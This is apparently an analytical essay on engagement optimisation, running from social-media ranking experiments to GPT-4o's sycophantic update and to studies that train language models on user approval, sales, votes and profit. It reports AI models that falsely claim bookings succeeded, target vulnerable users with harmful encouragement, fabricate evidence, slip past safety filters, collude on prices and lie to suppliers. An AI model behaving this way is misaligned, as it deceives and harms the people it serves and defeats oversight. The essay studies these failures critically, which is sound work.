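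Facebook staff later found that false content spread less when they reduced the algorithm's boost for posts predicted to be reshared down a long chain. Facebook reduced the boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020. When a team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change, but according to an internal memo he would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, an engagement metric. Guardrail metrics normally protect users from the pursuit of engagement, but in this case Facebook used engagement as the guardrail, which blocked the wider fix.

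A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. That is true, and evidence from memos and complaints can't separate the algorithm's effects from everything else happening in politics. Randomized experiments can do this better, at least for effects on individual users.

### What ranking shows people, and whether they want it

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet. The table shows the difference between the ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

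| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the user felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in anger would move a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, while a rise of 0.06 in how much people wanted the tweet would move it only to the 52nd. The ranked political tweets also expressed more hostility toward the user's opponents (+0.24) and left users with a lower opinion of those opponents (−0.17). Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Users' behavior therefore favored the ranking much more clearly than their answers did, and for political tweets their answers did not favor it.

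Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter feed based on what people said they wanted, choosing each user's ten preferred tweets from the twenty or so collected. The result was less angry and less partisan, but it removed mainly attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and ranking had already selected half of them for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones that people liked better. Still, people sometimes want hostile content, so asking them what they want won't always remove it.

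Engagement ranking has mixed effects on the content people see. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds showing the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. These users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both sites, but less uncivil content on Facebook. A comment in Tech Policy Press concludes that such a feed isn't a reasonable alternative, partly because it doesn't limit people who post constantly.

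Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed, but temporary changes to that feed may partly explain the result. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, report that Facebook made 63 emergency changes around the time of the experiment to limit false claims about the election. Using other data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while the changes were probably in force. The two studies define untrustworthy content differently, so the second figure can't be subtracted from the first, but Facebook's normal ranking probably reduces untrustworthy content by less than the experiment suggests.

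### Whether ranking changes political attitudes

In the same experiment, people with newest-first feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. After three months, however, their political knowledge, hostility toward the other party and views on issues had not changed significantly.

This is good evidence that switching one person's feed for three months does little to change her politics. It is weaker evidence about how ranking affects politics as a whole, because the friends, publishers and parties whose posts she saw were still writing for an audience with ranked feeds. If the Polish party had made its posts more negative to suit the algorithm, people in both groups would have seen them, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change.

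Switching off an algorithmic feed may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists and that they kept following them after it was switched off, which likely explains the difference.

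Neither switch significantly changed people's well-being or how they felt about the opposing party. The conservative shift may have little to do with engagement, because X's ranking could reflect other aims of its owner. Most X users had kept the default algorithmic feed, so those who had chosen the chronological one may not have been typical.

A more targeted experiment did change users' feelings toward the opposing party. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) had 1,256 X users install a browser extension before the 2024 election. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these features down some users' feeds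 and added such posts to other users' feeds. The researchers did not remove any posts (Stanford University, 2025).

After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party's supporters 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than a control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to at least three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States, which makes a small shift sound large. The first estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 4.06 points. People also felt less angry while reading the calmer feed, but this effect did not appear in the survey afterward.

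It is unclear whether a platform would lose money by showing less hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reshares or likes, though their study was too small to rule out modest effects. They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility mostly by promoting political posts in general. By contrast, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, which reduced both time spent and the number of ads people saw. Hiding posts is a stronger intervention than moving them down. If this result holds generally, a system that learns from time spent will tend to keep toxic posts in view.

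### GPT-4o's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes failures both in training the model and in deciding to release it.

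OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

A small invented example shows how that could happen. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the prediction of users' ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the scores are

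honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

Training favors the honest reply when the weight w is below one third and flattery when it is higher, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

Thumbs-up ratings are opinions, so they are a judgment-based reward. OpenAI considered outcomes when it decided whether to release the model. It gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use. The results were favorable, as were most of OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of those tests checked specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the test seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call". It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous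 version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report on a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Engineers had built many candidate updates and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation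 going.

OpenAI's accounts mention "usage patterns" but not daily return, so that detail depends on employees the Times does not name. The investigation also suggests that the rollback was less complete than it seemed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

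### Selecting a release is also optimization

Even if OpenAI never trained its models on return rates, choosing the version with the highest return rate would favor whatever traits bring people back. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of replies. Chai did much the same when it compared reward models by thirty-day retention.

A few simple assumptions are enough to estimate the size of the effect. Suppose a company has five candidates whose return rates follow a normal distribution, and it releases the one with the highest rate. On average, that rate will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with the return rate, the winner will on average be 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate. If the company builds its next five candidates from the winner, they vary as much as before, and it repeats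 this for each release, the model will be 2.9 standard deviations more flattering after five releases than at the start. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, though nothing suggests that it chose them all in this way. Noise in the tests would slow the drift, and a good test for sycophancy could stop it.

Each choice among five versions applies much less pressure than thousands of training steps would, but selection can use metrics that are too slow or too noisy for training. A company can choose between versions by comparing their average return visits, without working out which of a model's many replies brought a person back, as it would have to do to train on that metric. The engineers also see which versions win and will build more like them, so the metric can influence training even if it never appears in the reward.

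An average also hides rare harms. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse, and some would have been ill anyway. But in a test with 10,000 users, 0.07% is seven people. Even if a new version harmed all seven, the average would barely change, and if they began talking to it every day, that small change would favor the new version.

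### Do people come back to what serves them?

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A Facebook employee made a similar argument in a 2018 training video, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. The argument has a lot of merit. Someone who gets broken code or wrong directions has a good reason to go elsewhere, and knows things about their own needs that no rater does. YouTube's watch time was a better guide than clicks because it reflected whether viewers stayed once they had seen what they were getting. Banning the use of return rates would also make it harder for a company to notice that a product had become worse.

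Retention is a reliable sign of benefit only if people can tell whether a product is helping them and can leave if it isn't. Flattery makes it harder to tell, because a person who hears that her plan is brilliant has less reason to doubt the chatbot. Habit makes it harder to leave. On Facebook, people may also stay because their friends are there, which would help explain how daily use could rise while many users thought their feeds were getting worse. A good product can even have a low return rate, since someone whose problem is fully solved may have no reason to come back the next day.

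Research by OpenAI and MIT suggests that heavy chatbot use is a poor sign that users are benefiting. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, and the MIT Media Lab says that both the model's and the user's behavior can influence the results. Whatever the cause, a metric that rewards more use gives the highest scores for the users who are, on average, doing worst.

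The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters looking for such cases can't establish how common they are, or what would have happened without the chatbot. But the cases do show that a person can return to a chatbot every day, for hours at a time, while their life is getting much worse.

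Users returning is therefore better evidence of benefit for a coding agent than for a chatbot that people ask about their relationships or their sanity, because the coding agent's users can run the code and switch to a competitor. People use ChatGPT for both purposes, and its return rate combines them.

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and outside psychiatrists who compared the two found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Better answers or a faster app could bring in those users without flattery. After the April episode, OpenAI had also promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behavior even when the A/B tests looked good.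 A target for daily users makes that promise harder to keep, because the versions it would block are the ones that help meet the target.

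## Experiments that trained language models on sales, votes and user approval

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's training of GPT-4o, so they can't tell how much of its flattery came from users' ratings. They can study the effect by training another model on people's reactions and comparing it with the same model before that training. Most of these experiments simulate the people with language models, because exposing real users to a model that is learning to exploit them would be expensive and possibly unethical.

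### Rounds of simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion weights. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO), which learns from individual examples marked good or bad, to make the approved replies more probable and the disapproved ones less so. The updated model held the next round of conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings leveled off.

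| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes an urge, such as gambling or taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
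| Politics | A user reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In the booking setting, the user couldn't see the tool's error message and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In other conversations it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or kept requesting details as if nothing had failed.

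Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation after training, a pharmacist with a lottery habit said she was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The model called her plan "clever" and advised her to monitor the inventory closely.

A thumbs-up is only an opinion, but it shares a weakness with sales and votes, because all three depend on a decision by someone whose beliefs the agent has just influenced. A traveler who wrongly believes she has a flight gives a thumbs-up, just as a misled shopper buys the wrong television. The shopper may take more care because she is spending money, but she too relies on false information. A record of whether the traveler boarded her plane would be much harder for the agent to influence, since a false confirmation can't get her a seat.

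### Two users in a hundred

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in the therapy setting into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot's notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating everyone else appropriately.

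A hypothetical example shows why training favors this. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sensible advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 3 and sensible advice 8.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 3.12 |
| Give everyone sensible advice | 7.94 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting gives the highest average, but only by 0.08, so a company watching its overall ratings would see nothing alarming. A small share of users can also supply plenty of training examples, since 2% of a million users is 20,000 people.

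The model could learn to identify gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned to use this clue. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, the model had to tell the users apart during the conversation. In that setup, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

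Williams and colleagues point out that a model can't adapt to a paid rater's particular weaknesses because it usually knows nothing about her. A sales agent with access to a customer's purchase history could tailor its approach to that customer's weaknesses. However, the simulation probably made targeting easier than it would be in practice, because its gameable users responded consistently and often came with a reliable clue that they were gameable.

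### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behavior into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the errors. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. It had trained only on borderline cases, and if the more encouraging replies among those got higher ratings, it may have learned to be even more encouraging.

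Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the scores did not differ. Adding safe examples to the training data improved the test scores but left the harmful behavior in the therapy setting largely intact. The tests use prompts such as quiz questions, unfinished sentences and requests for feedback on poems, which lack the cues that trigger the behavior. To detect it, a company would need to test its model on conversations like those of its own users, including unusual ones.

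Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers let the trained model reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model. But some of the settings were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action then enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it would.

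### Competing for shoppers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience with sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing each of 20 film characters.

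In the simpler method, the researchers trained the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested both methods on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a single pass through the training data. They then compared each trained model's messages with the original model's and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content.

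In the table, a gain of 6.3 means the audience preferred the trained model's message 56.3% of the time. The other columns show the share of messages, before and after training, that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Model and method | Sales gain | Misrepresentation | Election gain | Disinformation | Social media gain | Disinformation |
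|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% | 2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, with comments | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, choices only | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | 4.2 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, with comments | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs. The run with the 6.3-point sales gain had 5.7% more misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, although Llama's disinformation rose 26.2%. Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run.

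The first task also measured sales only loosely. The simulated shoppers had to choose between two descriptions of the same product and couldn't decline to buy, so the experiment doesn't show that the shop would sell more.

Relative changes make some harms look larger than they are. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1%, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and El and Zou's margins of error don't rule it out because they come from repeating GPT-4o's judgments, not the training. The clearest change in the table is the rise in Qwen's social media posts flagged for disinformation, from about 17 to as many as 49. Llama's disinformation in the same task fell under both methods, even though its posts became more popular.

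False claims also can't explain most of the gain in sales. In Llama's best run, training raised the share of pitches flagged for misrepresentation by 0.13 percentage points. Even if every additional flagged pitch won a sale that Llama would otherwise have lost, these pitches would account for only 0.13 points of the 6.3-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, most of the gain came from more appealing pitches.

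### What the audience and the judge could see

To test for disinformation, GPT-4o checked only whether a message contained numbers that were not in the source. It would flag a post that reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the article said at least 78, but not an invented claim without a number. People checked 20 examples for each of the five tests and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 in each of four tests and on 16 in the test for encouraging harmful acts. That agreement is decent, but a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches would flag about 10 in 1,024, as many as Qwen's total before training.

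El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of one based on film characters. The trained models' messages again won more often. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell by 5.7%. Some of the harm therefore seems to depend on the simulated audience.

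A check with real people supports the claim that the training made sales pitches more persuasive. Across 49 products, 38 participants preferred the pitches from Llama trained with comments in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). El and Zou's significance test treats the choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each product. If answers about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would be about 1.7 times as wide, but the result would still probably not be due to chance. The participants bought nothing and never learned whether a pitch was true, so the check can't show whether the training would harm buyers.

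### Separating persuasion from deception

Neither study trained a comparison model to persuade honestly, so it is hard to tell whether any training in persuasion leads to deception or only training with a reward that doesn't depend on how the model persuades. El and Zou also didn't train a model on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much the extra training changes a model regardless of what the audience prefers.

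In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and persuade a simulated juror to convict. The reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor model could check for fabrications. With a skeptical juror, training Qwen3-8B raised the change in belief from 0.37 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is certainty, and raised fabrications from about one per trial to more than six.

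The researchers first tried to prevent this by training the models on examples of honest persuasion. The models used fewer deceptive or coercive tactics at first, but soon returned to them once training rewarded only the juror's belief. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting these tactics by more than half. The models still became more persuasive, but only by about a quarter. Combining the penalty with honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini improved the result for Qwen3-8B, which used 60.5% fewer forbidden tactics and became 48.5% more persuasive.

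Training a model to persuade therefore does not inevitably make it deceptive, though discouraging deception has a drawback. The reduction in forbidden tactics may also look larger than it was, because the same auditor model imposed the penalties and measured the results, and the trained models may have learned to evade it. Teaching the models to recognize fabrications made them almost perfect at spotting false claims, but they used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

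Bargaining experiments use a reward closer to revenue. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to maximize its own profit when haggling over goods such as rice. It got better prices, but its honesty, which a judge scored from 0 to 4, fell by about 0.35 points when it was the buyer and by up to 0.72 when it was the seller. In one test, trained sellers charged more on average than the goods were worth to the buyer. When the researchers allowed only price offers, with no written messages, the trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, so that advantage seems to have depended on what the buyer wrote.

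A seller can also earn more without lying. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a seller agent with 30 billion weights that learned to refuse low opening offers and make better counteroffers. It scored higher than GPT-5.4 on a reward based partly on profit, although GPT-5.4 closed more deals.

### A null result

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in lying after training that rewarded a company's preferred outcome. It tested customer-service agents that knew a customer was owed something, such as a refund, but had a business reason to deny it. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of these cases before the training and in 50% to 53% after it, depending on the method. Training on the outcome owed to the customer reduced lying to 40% with one method.

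This doesn't contradict El and Zou's results. The experiment had a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so it could not have detected changes as small as most of theirs. The company's preferred outcome also occurred in only 10% of the untrained model's attempts, compared with 49% for the outcome owed to the customer, so the model had fewer examples of it to learn from.

The same study shows why a control for the training itself matters. In a separate test, the researchers trained one version of the model on dialogues chosen for lying and another on dialogues chosen for honesty. In conversations without a business incentive, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 77% in both versions, so the choice of dialogues can't explain the increase.

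Results from small models may not carry over to the best current ones. Without extra training, GPT-5.5 never lied in the scored cases and Claude Opus 4.8 lied in less than 2% of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. Experiments on models that already lie half the time can't show whether training an honest model on sales would make it dishonest, or how quickly.

### A test with real customers

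A decisive experiment would randomly assign real customers to sales agents that differ only in their training:

- the original model
- a model trained on sales
- a model trained on sales with a penalty for false claims
- a model trained on randomly chosen conversations

Each kind of training would need several separately trained models, since any one of them might turn out unusually honest or dishonest by luck.

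Besides sales, the researchers would record false claims. Human checkers would compare each agent's statements with the product records without knowing which agent made them. The researchers would also ask buyers what they believed about the product when they paid, because an agent can mislead people without saying anything false. Months later, they would record returns and ask buyers whether they would make the same purchase again. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a partial model for this design. Its experiments in the United States, Britain and India measured manipulative tactics separately from their effects on people's beliefs and behavior, and some of the decisions had real stakes.

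By the formula used earlier for retention, the experiment would need about 6,700 checked conversations per group to reliably detect a rise in false claims from 0.91% to 1.43%. Even an experiment that large could fail to show that an agent was targeting the most trusting customers. If the agent raised its rate of false claims from 1% to 30% for the most trusting 2% of customers, the overall rate would rise only to 1.58%. The researchers could survey customers beforehand about how readily they trust sales advice, then report the results for the most trusting separately.

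If the agent trained only on sales made more false claims than the one trained on random conversations, the sales reward would probably be the cause. If the agent with the penalty sold about as much while misleading fewer people, companies would have little reason to leave the penalty out. The seller would also have to refund misled customers and agree beforehand on how much harm would end the trial.

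## Harms to people whom the metric does not count

Asking buyers a year later whether they were glad they bought the product would still leave out everyone who didn't buy it. Suppose a sales agent emails an advertisement to 1,000 strangers. The mailing earns the company $10, and each stranger spends about ten seconds reading and deleting it. At $18 an hour, that time is worth 5 cents a person, or $50 in all, so the mailing does $40 more harm than good.

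Economists call a cost like this an *externality*, because it falls outside the transaction that caused it. The strangers are *third parties*, people who are affected by the agent but are neither its principal nor counted in its metric. If the agent's only alternative is to send nothing and earn $0, the average reward is $5. The mailing earns $10, which is above average, so training makes it more likely. If the reward included the strangers' time, the mailing would score −$40 and the average would be −$20, so training would make the mailing less likely.

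From the company's point of view, the metric is correct, because the $10 is real and the mailing caused it. Measuring for longer wouldn't help much. An annoyed customer may eventually cancel, which lowers the company's revenue, but a stranger has no subscription to cancel. The metric also misses benefits to outsiders. For example, an agent that publishes a fix for a common software fault earns nothing from the strangers who use it.

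A sales ledger does not record the time that strangers lose to the email. A human rater who saw the mailing list might object to it, even if her instructions did not mention strangers. But a rater who read only one copy of the email might find it polite, because the harm comes from sending it to so many people.

### High prices without an agreement

Economists have studied this problem most closely in pricing. A buyer's payment counts toward the seller's profit, but her loss from paying too much does not. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning algorithms compete as sellers. The algorithms used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, p), of the long-run profit from charging price p after recent prices s. After each round, it updates the estimate:

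Q(s, p) ← (1 − k) Q(s, p) + k [profit + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here k sets the learning speed, δ is the weight on future profit, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the next prices p′ that the seller could charge. The last term lets an algorithm learn that a price cut is profitable today but leads to lower profits later.

The algorithms consistently learned, without communicating, to charge *supracompetitive* prices (prices above those that competition would produce). If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

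The incentives are easy to calculate for two identical sellers. In a standard version of the model, each unit costs $1 to make, and seller i sells this many units a round:

qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The table compares the competitive price with the price a single owner of both companies would charge. Buyers' surplus is the value of the goods to buyers minus what they pay.

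| | Price | Profit per seller | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.47 | $22.3 | $71.5 |
| Single owner | $1.92 | $33.7 | $32.7 |

Moving to the higher price costs buyers about $39 per round. The two sellers together gain about $23 of that, and the remaining $16 or so benefits nobody. A seller who secretly cuts its price to $1.66 gains about $7 in that round. If its rival responds by competing, the seller who cut its price then earns about $11 less per round than it did at the high price. Rewarding an algorithm for long-run profit therefore gives it a good incentive to keep the high price.

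A rater would probably not catch this. She might approve "$1.92, in line with the market" because she cannot know that the price would have been $1.47 under competition.

### Petrol stations and language models

Something similar may have happened in Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied changes in stations' margins, the difference between their prices and their costs. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues reports that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, they found no change if one adopted the software and a 28% increase if both did. On a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a liter, that increase would be just over 2 cents, which few drivers would notice.

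This pattern suggests that the software did more than predict demand better, since better predictions should also have helped stations without competitors. But the researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behavior. Stations that adopted it may also differ from those that didn't, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to help separate the software's effect from local conditions. The study can't show how the software arrived at its prices.

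Critics of the laboratory work doubt that companies would use Q-learning, because it needs long, costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether the problem also arises with language models, which a company can use without further training. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing companies over 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for later rounds. The researchers instructed each copy to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or disclosing that the competitor was also a computer.

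The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other said that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher ones, with total profits close to the monopoly level. A manager could easily have written either set without intending to fix prices.

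Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high by returning a simulation to an earlier point, replacing the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and running it forward again. The model then set substantially higher prices, so its tendency to avoid price wars was part of the cause. It is unclear which part of its original training produced that tendency. Nobody had trained it on profit in this market, whereas Calvano and colleagues' algorithms learned from profit directly.

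The simulated market was much simpler than a real one, with two sellers, steady costs and no way for a new company to enter and undercut them. Fish and colleagues found similar results with random noise, unequal demand, different algorithms and a newer model, GPT-5.2, so the result is less likely to depend on one odd setup. They also note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Together with the petrol study, the simulations are fairly good evidence that profit-seeking software can raise prices without an agreement, but they don't show how often that happens.

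### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives language models more opportunities to misbehave. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. It starts with $500, finds suppliers and handles customer complaints. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

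Andon Labs instructed these models to make as much money as they could, but did not train them on the money they made. The results therefore show how existing models behave when given a financial goal, and are only weak evidence of what models would learn from training on profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these balances from solo games and describes the models' conduct in both versions.

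| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

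The most profitable model was also honest, so a high score didn't require misconduct, but the score didn't penalize misconduct either. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier that it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the false price, and the saving raised the balance just as an honest discount would have. Refusing a refund also leaves more money in the account, whether or not the customer deserved one.

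The cartels did not always last. The Ukrainian report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements. Breaking a price-fixing agreement is dishonest toward the other sellers but good for buyers, though Sol's buyers saved only a cent per drink.

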